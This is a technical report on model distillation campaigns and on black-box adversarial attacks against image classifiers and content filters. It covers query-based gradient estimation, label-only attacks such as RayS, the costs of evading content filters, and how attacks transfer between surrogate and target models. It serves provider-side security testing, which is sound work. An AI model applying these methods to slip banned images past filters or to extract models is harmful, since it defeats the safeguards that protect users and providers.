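Public benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation, as the American think tank SCSP cautions in its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. On the report's index of more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US advisory traces the distillation campaigns back to at least late 2024, near the end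 of the period when the gap was closing. If they began no earlier, the timing counts somewhat against distillation as the main cause. This evidence is not decisive, because the January 2025 low came from DeepSeek's R1, one of the models in dispute.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much ability a model gained from them. An exchange may be a long coding session or a one-word grade. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected. Extra exchanges may also add little. Liang, Ye and colleagues found that their copies improved quickly with a few examples and only slightly after that. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the collected exchanges and compare the results. The accused companies could do this, and Anthropic could run a similar test on an open model.

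Nearly all the evidence comes from parties with something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it says the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits. The US agencies published their advisory as part of a wider government push against distillation, while Chinese ministries have an interest in defending Chinese companies. SCSP describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The counts are still good evidence that large campaigns took place, because Anthropic can see its own traffic and Google independently reported the same kind of activity. They are weaker evidence of who was responsible, and outsiders can learn very little from them about what the campaigns achieved.

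Any gains may also be hard to sustain. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

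### Traffic patterns to look for

Anthropic, the three agencies and SecureWorld describe many of the same warning signs. Most of them can have an innocent explanation:

| Pattern | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|
| Thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at a narrow skill | A company running a benchmark or working through a backlog of documents |
| Large batches of requests to grade answers | Researchers evaluating their own model |
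| A new account that reaches its usage limit at once | A business moving an existing product to the service |
| A personal subscription used as heavily as a large company's account | A programmer who leaves coding agents running |
| Many accounts with similar registration or payment details | A university or employer buying access for its staff |
| Accounts whose traffic rises and falls together | Separate offices running the same scheduled job |
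| A sudden move to a new model within a day of its release | Developers keen to try it |
| New accounts that take over the same work just after a ban | A legitimate customer banned by mistake |

Several of these patterns cannbe seen only by comparing accounts. If 400 accounts each send 50 variations of a data-analysis prompt in a day, each account looks like a busy analyst's, but together they send 20,000. To notice the total, the provider has to group accounts by payment details, timing or the wording of their prompts. Combinations of signs are more informative than single signs. A university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, but its staff are unlikely to send the same prompt from all of them and switch to a new model on the same day.

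Relayed customer requests are harder to recognise, because real people wrote them for ordinary purposes. A provider may recognise them by the accounts they pass through, which can share payment details or serve customers with unrelated needs. A developer that buys old transcripts sends the provider no requests, so monitoring can at best catch the reseller that collected the transcripts.

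## Testing whether repeated queries can find inputs that fool the model

An attacker who only wants to get one input past a model can try to do so without copying the model first. They can alter the input, send it, check the answer and repeat until the model gets it wrong. A provider can run the same search against its own service, often with free software. The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the service returns confidence scores or only hard labels.

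### Estimating a gradient from confidence scores

To run PGD, an attacker must know how the model's output changes with each pixel value. An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate this by finite differences, without the weights. They query the model with one pixel value raised slightly and again with it lowered by the same amount from the original, then compare the two scores. Suppose the correct class scores 0.8397 when the value is 0.001 higher and 0.8403 when it is 0.001 lower. The slope is −0.0006/0.002 = −0.3, so raising this pixel value lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. If the service rounded its scores to two decimals, both would be 0.84 and the attacker could not measure the slope.

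A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient at two queries per value takes 301,056 queries. At $1 per 1,000 queries that costs $301, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) cut the number by changing all the pixel values at once. The attacker generates *n* images of random noise, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, adds a small multiple σ of each to the input *x*, subtracts the same amount, and combines the scores *p*:

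*g* = (1/2*n*σ) Σ [*p*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *p*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)] *u*ᵢ

Each difference gives the slope in one random direction. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging the results gives a vector that points roughly along the true gradient. For example, if an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 1), the slope is 4 in the direction (1, 1) and 2 in the direction (1, −1). The weighted directions are (4, 4) and (2, −2), and their average is (3, 1). For a real image, a few dozen directions give only a rough estimate of the gradient, but PGD can still make progress with it.

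In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, researchers at MIT used 50 queries per estimate against an ImageNet classifier. Their attacks were targeted at randomly chosen classes, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confidence scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $12 |
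| Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $50 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $2,700 |

When only labels were available, the researchers had to substitute for the score by sending 50 randomly altered versions of each image and counting how many received the target label. This multiplied the number of queries by 50.

They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some labels. They gradually changed a photograph of a dog into a picture of skiers that the service still labelled "dog", with a score of 91%. The final picture had to stay within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the original skiers picture. This one example shows that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it succeeds.

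### Random search

An attacker with confidence scores can also do without a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full limit ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set each colour inside it to its original value plus ε or minus ε.
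3. Query the model. Keep the square if it has reduced the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start out 50 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters respond to small square patches. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the attack took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed scattered pixels independently.

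With an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture, untargeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers gave these results:

| Network | Attacks that failed | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the pictures. Part of the improvement over the MIT results comes from the easier task, since any wrong label counted as a success. But Bandits, a refined form of gradient estimation, averaged 957 queries on the same task against Inception v3, almost five times as many as Square Attack.

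PGD sometimes fails only because a model's gradients are misleading, so random search is also a useful check on white-box tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes, but used an L2 limit of 2.5. The classifier kept 36.0% accuracy under PGD with 100 random starts and only 2.4% under Square Attack. A provider should therefore run a random search even if its model has passed a white-box test.

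### Searching with hard labels alone

A small change to an input rarely changes its hard label, so an attacker who sees only labels usually has no difference to measure. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and making it more like the original. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts with an image of the target class.

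In each round, the attacker moves the image by a short random step that keeps it equally far from the original. If the label is still wrong, they move the image slightly closer to the original. They undo any move that makes the model classify the image correctly. The image therefore travels along the decision boundary and gradually approaches the original.

HopSkipJump, a method from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, makes better use of each answer. It repeats three steps:

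1. Search between the current image and the original, halving the interval each time, for a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add 100 or more small random changes to that point, one at a time, and query each result. Average the changes, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly away from the region that the model labels correctly.
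3. Move the image in that direction, then return to the first step.

The Boundary Attack learns little from a move that it has to undo, whereas HopSkipJump uses correct and incorrect answers alike to estimate the direction. On 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance from the original fell as follows:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
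| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

At a limit of 0.05, untargeted HopSkipJump fooled the model on fewer than half the pictures after 1,000 queries and on more than half after 5,000. The targeted version still fooled it on fewer than half after 20,000. The comparison with the Boundary Attack is somewhat unfair because that attack was designed for the L2 norm.

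RayS, a later label-only method, needs far fewer queries than HopSkipJump. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and reverses the direction of the change in one rectangular block at a time. It keeps a reversal if a smaller change then fools the model. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared the two methods on a ResNet-50. To reach a median L-infinity distance of 8/255, HopSkipJump took 3,591 queries and RayS took 328.

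At $1 per 1,000 queries, 328 queries cost 33 cents, so returning only labels gives little protection against untargeted attacks. The 2018 experiment used 2.7 million queries for a harder, targeted task, which researchers are still working on, for example in *GuidedRay* (2026). A provider should treat any published query count as an upper limit on what a skilled attacker needs.

### What Contract and Conquer guarantees

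None of these methods is certain to find an adversarial example. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) presents a method that is mathematically guaranteed to fool a black-box model within a fixed number of rounds. The attacker trains a surrogate on the target's answers to about 300 pictures, including the one they want to alter, then searches within the limit ε for an altered version that fools the surrogate. They try this version on the target. If the target answers correctly, they add that answer to the training data, retrain the surrogate and search again in a smaller area around the failed attempt.

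The area shrinks by at least a factor *c* in each round. The guarantee takes effect after *r* rounds, where *r* is the smallest whole number for which

*c*ʳε ≤ *m*/γ.

Here γ is the fastest rate at which the surrogate's scores can change as the image changes, and *m* is a safety margin. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The rate γ is finite.
- After each retraining, the surrogate gives the target's label for every training picture, and its top score leads the next by more than 2*m*.
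- In every round, the attacker finds an adversarial example for the surrogate inside the shrinking area.

The argument depends mainly on the last assumption, that the attacker can always fool the surrogate. If the target labels every attempt correctly, the surrogate learns those labels, so it scores the correct label for the latest failed attempt clearly above the others. Once the search area is small enough, no image inside it can change which label scores highest. The next attack on the surrogate must then fail, which contradicts the assumption. The attacker can therefore keep fooling the surrogate indefinitely only if the target has already mislabeled an attempt.

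In practice, the guarantee means that the attacker will fool the target unless they first become unable to fool the surrogate. If the target labels every image within the limit correctly, no method can find an adversarial example, and this one will end with the attacker unable to fool the surrogate. A tester can't tell in advance which outcome to expect.

The guarantee also applies only after many rounds. In the experiments, ε was 0.125, *c* was 0.99 and the usual budget was 500 queries. The training pictures used 300 of these, leaving at most 200 rounds, and 0.99²⁰⁰ × 0.125 is about 0.017. The guarantee would apply within the budget only if a change of 0.017 per pixel could never move the surrogate's scores by more than *m*. Chistyakova and Pautov give no values for *m* or γ, but an ordinary network seems unlikely to meet this condition, since Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet with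 a change of 0.007.

In the experiments, the method fooled a ResNet-50 on all 100 ImageNet pictures, using hard labels and an average of 488 queries. The mean L-infinity distance was 0.153, compared with 0.361 for HopSkipJump using a similar number of queries. That mean is above the starting limit of 0.125, so if both figures use the same pixel scale, at least some of the successes fall outside the guarantee.

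Chistyakova and Pautov also left RayS out of their comparison. Debenedetti and colleagues reached a median distance of 0.031 with RayS, using 328 queries on the same type of network. The two experiments used different pictures, and one reports a mean and the other a median, but those differences probably can't explain a fivefold gap. A provider that wants a demanding label-only test should start with RayS.

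### When some queries cost more than others

A filter for banned content doesn't treat all queries alike. An accepted picture costs the attacker almost nothing, while a rejected one may count towards the suspension of their account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

cost = *Q*(total) × *c*(query) + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged),

where *Q* is a number of queries and *c* a cost. They ran attacks on ImageNet and counted a query as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. The figures are medians:

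| Attack | Limit | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity, 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent and the service closes an account after seven flagged pictures. If a new account costs the attacker $7, each flagged query adds about $1. RayS would then cost about $244 per picture instead of 33 cents, and HopSkipJump about $1,793 instead of $3.59. Closing accounts would raise the attacker's costs far more than any plausible increase in the price of a query.

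Debenedetti and colleagues also used 200 pictures to attack a commercial detector of sexual images. The RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median distance of 32/255, which is a visible change. A version designed to avoid flags needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. At seven flags per account, an attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. The detector was harder to fool than the ImageNet classifier, probably because it accepted only pictures with 256 levels per colour, which rules out very fine adjustments.

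*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports further improvements of up to 40% in some settings. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, though this is true only if someone counts them across accounts.

### Reporting the results

A provider should run the test once with account limits and monitoring switched off, to test the model alone, and once with them on, to test the whole service. The second run also shows whether any detector of near-duplicate queries flags the attack. In both runs, testers should save each finished picture in a format that customers can upload and submit it again, because rounding the pixel values when saving can undo a very small alteration.

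The report should include:

- the form of output, and whether the attack was targeted
- the norm, the perturbation limit and the pixel scale
- the success rate at several query budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, for pictures that the model originally labelled correctly
- the total number of queries and the number that the service flagged or refused
- the cost in money for each success, including the cost of failed attempts

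An attack's success rate is meaningful only with a limit on the size of the perturbation. HopSkipJump had a 100% success rate in the Contract and Conquer experiment on ImageNet, but it starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. It can therefore always return one, though the perturbation may be large.

Counting only successful attempts understates how many queries an attack needs. Suppose a tester tries 100 pictures with a limit of 500 queries each. The attack succeeds on 40 pictures after an average of 200 queries and fails on the other 60 after using all 500. The total is 8,000 + 30,000 = 38,000 queries, or 950 per success. The average over successes also leaves out the 60% chance of failure, which matters to an attacker who needs one particular picture to get through.

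If the attack fails on all 100 randomly chosen pictures, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a filter that checks a million banned pictures a year would let 30,000 through.

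## Why attacks built on one network fool another

An adversarial example built on a surrogate helps an attacker only if the target also misclassifies it. The two networks may differ in design and training data, so it isn't obvious that they would make the same mistakes. The main explanations all start from the idea that networks trained for the same task respond to many of the same details.

### How much of a step carries over

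In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) estimated how far a step computed on the surrogate raises the target's loss. Let *g* be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and *s* the gradient of the surrogate's. A small alteration *d* raises the target's loss by about *d* · *g*, which is the change to each pixel multiplied by the slope there, summed over all pixels. Under an L2 limit, the alteration that raises the surrogate's loss most is a step of length ε along its gradient:

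*d* = ε*s*/‖*s*‖

The effect on the target is therefore

rise in loss ≈ ε(*s* · *g*)/‖*s*‖ = ε‖*g*‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker steps along *g* itself, so the cosine is 1 and the rise is ε‖*g*‖. With a cosine of 0.25, the same step achieves a quarter of that, and the attacker needs a step four times as long to make up for it.

Suppose a picture has 16 pixels and the target's loss has a slope of 1 for each of them, so that ‖*g*‖ = √16 = 4. With ε = 1, a white-box attacker changes every pixel by 0.25 and raises the loss by 16 × 0.25 = 4. An attacker using a surrogate that responds only to the first pixel changes that pixel by 1 and raises the target's loss by 1, a quarter as much, because the cosine between the two networks' gradients is 1/4.

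A step whose cosine with the target's gradient is only 0.25 is still almost 100 times as effective as random noise of the same size, which typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 in a colour image with 150,528 values. Under an L-infinity limit, the effect depends instead on where the signs of the two networks' gradients agree. If they agree on pixels that account for 62.5% of the target's total slope and disagree on the rest, the transferred attack again achieves a quarter of the white-box effect.

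The estimate assumes the loss is nearly linear over the whole step. This is reasonable for small steps, but a step four times as long may reach a region where the slope has changed.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas using several kinds of model, including small neural networks, to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates on 5,900 pictures that the targets had never seen, and sent the targets no queries. The better a surrogate's gradient aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to matching the white-box attack. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the pictures did about as well. The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps.

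Attacks built on smoother surrogates, which were trained with a penalty on large weights, generally transferred better than attacks built on more flexible models of the same kind. A flexible model's loss has many small peaks that depend on its training images, and an attack can end on a peak that the target doesn't have.

An attacker can't calculate the cosine without the target's gradient. A provider can, and doesn't even have to run an attack to do it.

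### Many directions in common

The gradient is the most effective direction for a small step, but weaker directions may be good enough. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. In the 16-pixel picture, changing any single pixel gives a cosine of 1/4, and there are 16 such changes, the maximum for that cosine (1/0.25²). If a quarter of the gradient step's effect is enough to change the label, an attacker has 16 independent ways to change it and needs only one that also works on the target.

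Tramèr and colleagues tested two small, fully connected digit classifiers and found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which altering an image fooled the surrogate. Of these, 25 also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate and 2 of them also fooled the target. The alterations had an L2 norm of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly over a digit, so they were easy to see.

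The same researchers measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. In the direction of an attack, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the original picture on average, and the target's was only another 0.32 away. An attacker who pushes the picture slightly past the surrogate's boundary will therefore often push it past the target's too.

Transfer isn't inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues modified the digit pictures so that adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, although both remained vulnerable to direct attacks. It is also unclear how well the idea of a compact shared space describes larger networks. *PubDef* (2023) reports some evidence of such a space for surrogates trained to resist altered inputs, based on 264 adversarial examples for each of three CIFAR-10 pictures.

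### Features that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why separately trained networks have similar gradients. Pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the correct label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, so different networks learn the same ones, and an attacker who alters those patterns can fool all of them.

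The paper defines this for two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *h* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. It is useful if the average of *y* · *h*(*x*) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker alters every picture to lower *y* · *h*(*x*) as far as the limit allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

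To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, the result is dogs labelled "ship" and lorries labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

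In a harder version, all the pictures from one class received the same wrong label, so their visible content taught the new network the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. This rules out Gabriel Goh's objection to the random version, that a little visible information about the new label may have leaked into the pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the link with transfer by training five architectures on the harder collection. Architectures that learned more from it were also more vulnerable to attacks built on the original network, a ResNet-50. Five architectures and one surrogate are limited evidence, but Preetum Nakkiran's work supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a network trained on them did not become a good classifier. Some adversarial examples therefore have other causes, but those that transfer seem to rely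 on shared features. Despite its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also acknowledges that this account explains transfer well.

If this is right, keeping a network's design secret gives limited protection when attackers can get similar training data.

### How attackers make transfer more likely

An attack can fit its surrogate too closely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) benchmarked more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings, with 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and an L-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the limit in many other studies. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column below averages the results for four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and differ considerably from a ResNet.

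| Attack | Success on the ResNet-50 | Average success on four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 40.5% |
| Momentum, with shuffled and rotated blocks | 99.0% | 77.1% |
| Momentum, with four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 54.4% |

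Taking ten attack steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the ResNet-50 surrogate but lowered it on the transformers. The extra steps exploited details of the surrogate that the other networks did not share.

**Momentum** makes the attack follow a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = μ*m*ₜ + ∇*L*/‖∇*L*‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(*m*ₜ₊₁))

Here ‖∇*L*‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. If μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is 5, 4 and −2 over three steps, the totals are 5, 9 and 7. The attack therefore keeps raising that pixel, whereas ordinary PGD would lower it at the third step. A brief reversal often reflects a small bump in the surrogate's loss, and momentum carries the attack past it.

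With **random input transformations**, the attacker resizes, shifts or rearranges the current picture in *N* different ways at each step and averages the surrogate's gradients over the *N* versions. An alteration that works only at one exact position or scale contributes little to the average. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, call this an implicit ensemble, because the same network behind *N* different transformations acts somewhat like *N* networks.

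**Ensembles of surrogates** combine several different networks. The attacker averages their outputs or losses and looks for a change to the input that raises the combined loss. This favors weaknesses that several of the networks share over those found in only one, and shared weaknesses are more likely to exist in the target.

Targeted attacks transfer less easily. A basic ensemble attack made each of the four transformers give the chosen label on fewer than 1% of pictures. But a method that learns which transformations to combine averaged 73.7% using a single ResNet-50 to build the attacks, so a provider can't assume that targeted transfer will fail.

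### Unfair comparisons between attacks

The table does not prove that rearranging blocks is better than using several surrogates. Attackers can combine the two, and Wang and colleagues warn against ranking methods across categories. Some papers on input transformations compared their methods only with attacks that change how the gradient is used, which made the new methods look better than a comparison with other transformations would have.

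Weak baselines are another problem. Variance tuning, an older method that averages gradients from points around the current image, reached 46.7% on the four transformers. AI-FGTM, a later method, reached only 21.4%, slightly less than ordinary momentum.

Differences in computation can also distort the results. An attack that averages gradients over 20 transformed pictures at each of ten steps calculates 200 gradients, while ordinary PGD calculates ten. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing transformation methods with the same number of transformed pictures. This matters more to researchers than to a provider, who needs to know how well the strongest practical attack works, even if its strength comes from extra computation.

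Wang and colleagues point out that newer public weights for the ResNet family are more robust than older ones, so a "ResNet-50" may be harder to attack in one paper than in another.

### What sixty deepfake detectors had in common

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested which similarities between surrogate and target affect whether attacks transfer. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six backbones (the main network design), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Each detector served as the surrogate for the other 59, which gave 3,540 pairs for each of two attacks. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and the other was CW-EOT, which averages over small random transformations. They ran both on 2,000 manipulated pictures with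 an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

A simple average over pairs with the same backbone could mislead, because those pairs might also share other properties. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared pairs that matched in everything else they had varied. The table gives the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared one property:

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
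|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Family (convolutional or transformer), with different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The most important property differed between the two attacks. The large effect of pretraining suggests that further training doesn't remove weaknesses inherited from public weights. A provider that started from a public network should assume that attackers will start from the same one.

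On average over all pairs, AutoAttack succeeded on only 7.2% of the pictures that the target had originally detected, and CW-EOT on 19.5%. These averages understate the risk because different surrogates fool the target on different pictures. Suppose ten surrogates each get a different ten out of 100 pictures past a detector. The average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who submits all ten versions of each picture gets one version of every picture through.

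Mamede and colleagues counted a picture as a success if either attack, built on any eligible surrogate, fooled the target. The success rate was 96.4% when all the other detectors were eligible. It was still 64.5% after they excluded every surrogate that shared the target's backbone or whose training data included all the manipulated pictures used to train the target.

The 64.5% is an upper bound because it applies only if the attacker tries every version and can see which one works. That would take 60 submissions per picture for most targets and 80 for those trained on every type of manipulation. Both are fewer than the 328 queries that RayS needed against a ResNet-50, though the two experiments used different tasks and measures of success.

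The detectors were also fairly weak on types of manipulation they had not been trained on. On a mixed test set, they scored a random fake above a random real picture only 75.3% of the time on average. Better detectors might be harder to fool. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

### When data, architecture and class balance differ

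Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, take the attacker's point of view. Someone building a surrogate usually doesn't know the target's data source, its architecture or how many examples of each class it learned from. Matching or missing each of these gives eight cases:

| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | Stronger |
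| 2 | Same | Same | Different | Stronger |
| 3 | Same | Different | Same | Weaker |
| 4 | Same | Different | Different | Weaker |
| 5 | Different | Same | Same | Stronger |
| 6 | Different | Same | Different | Stronger |
| 7 | Different | Different | Same | Weaker |
| 8 | Different | Different | Different | Weaker |

The researchers collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. Using three architectures and four levels of class balance, they produced 72 models and ran about 13,000 tests. Transfer fell most when the two networks had different architectures. The experiment probably overstates the effect of architecture alone, because the researchers fine-tuned existing networks, and models with the same architecture presumably also shared their pretraining.

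When one class made up only 20% of the training pictures, attackers could easily disguise its members as the majority class, but the reverse was very hard. This is a problem for content filters, since banned pictures are often the rarer class. Attacks also transferred better on telling men from women, where the models made the most mistakes, than on telling bicycles from motorbikes, where the models were almost perfect.

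Alecci and colleagues found that simple edits, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it, beat gradient-based attacks in about a quarter of comparisons, mostly when the two networks had different architectures. They allowed quite visible changes, so their results are weak evidence about attacks with a small epsilon.

Alecci and colleagues also found that the simplest surrogate was not always the best, and presented this as a disagreement with Demontis and colleagues. The two results may be compatible. Alecci and colleagues ranked different architectures by their number of parameters, while Demontis and colleagues compared smoother and more flexible versions of the same kind of model and warned against comparing complexity across different kinds of model.

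Mamede and colleagues describe a January 2026 study that applied the same grid to five deepfake detectors. The attacks remained effective even when both the model and the dataset differed.

### Choosing surrogates for a test

Nobody can test every surrogate an attacker might build, so Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing some that resemble the target and some that do not. They measure resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. They suggest using at least one surrogate that scores about 0.55 or more, at least one that scores about 0.35 or less, and more than two in total, preferably five or more.

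Cox and Bunzel did not test the proposal. Their thresholds come from earlier comparisons of convolutional networks, most of which scored between 0.32 and 0.57, and may not suit other designs. The general idea is sensible, though, and the controlled experiments suggest which differences to include:

1. **Start with the closest surrogate an attacker could build.** Use the same public pretrained weights as the target, if it has any, and the most similar data available outside the company.
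2. **Change one property at a time.** Add a surrogate with a different backbone, one with different pretraining, one with different data and one with a different class balance. Then add one that differs in all four. If the target's training taught it to resist altered inputs, include a surrogate with similar training.
3. **Check that the surrogates really differ.** Calculate their CKA scores, and the cosine between each surrogate's gradient and the target's on a few hundred pictures. If two surrogates give nearly the same results, replace one of them.
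4. **Run at least two kinds of attack from each surrogate.** One should use momentum and input transformations. Also attack all the surrogates together as an ensemble, and include random noise and simple edits for comparison.
5. **Submit the finished pictures to the real service.** Record which pictures each surrogate gets through, because success rates alone don't reveal how much the surrogates overlap.
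6. **Report the combined result as well as the average.** Give the success rate of the best single surrogate and the share of pictures that at least one version got through, with the number of submissions allowed per picture.
7. **Add surrogates until the combined share stops rising.** If the sixth surrogate still gets many new pictures through, the test has not yet found the limit of what transfer can achieve.

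## What transferred attacks achieve against commercial services

Researchers have been sending altered pictures to commercial services since 2016 and have reported success rates from 2% to about 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the attack, the size of the alterations and the definition of success, so the rates are weak evidence of which service is safest.

### Training a surrogate from a service's labels

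The first test used MetaMind, a service that trained networks automatically on customers' data and returned only labels. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and got a model with 94.97% accuracy, but couldn't see its design or weights. They then simulated an attacker with almost no data, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. In each round, they trained a surrogate on the target's labels, then made a new version of every digit for the next round.

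This last step is called Jacobian-based augmentation. The Jacobian lists how fast each of a network's outputs changes with each input. If *F*ᵧ is the surrogate's score for the label *y* that the target gave to the digit *x*, the new digit is

*x*′ = *x* + λ · sign(∇*F*ᵧ(*x*)),

where λ was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker therefore asks the target about inputs in directions where the surrogate's answer changes quickly. Random noise had not worked, because surrogates trained on the target's labels for it learned nothing useful.

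Each round doubles the number of digits, so six rounds take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. The final surrogate was only 67% accurate, but when the researchers used it to alter digits with the gradient sign method, under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, MetaMind's model misread 78.72% of them. The better-known figure of 84.24% came from a surrogate that started with 150 real MNIST digits.

The researchers repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. One version extended only 400 randomly chosen digits per round after the third round, which cut the total to 2,000 queries (800 + 3 × 400). It also periodically reversed the direction of the steps, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range.

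| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon misread | Google misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 800 | Deep network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 2,000, economical version | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 2,000, economical version | Deep network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 6,400 | Deep network | 96.78% | 97.17% |

At $1 per 1,000 queries, the cheapest of these attacks would cost 80 cents, but the targets were easy, and Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression. The attacks also changed every pixel by 0.3, which is plainly visible. The misclassification rates include the digits that the models would have misread without an attack, which were about 8% for both Amazon and Google.

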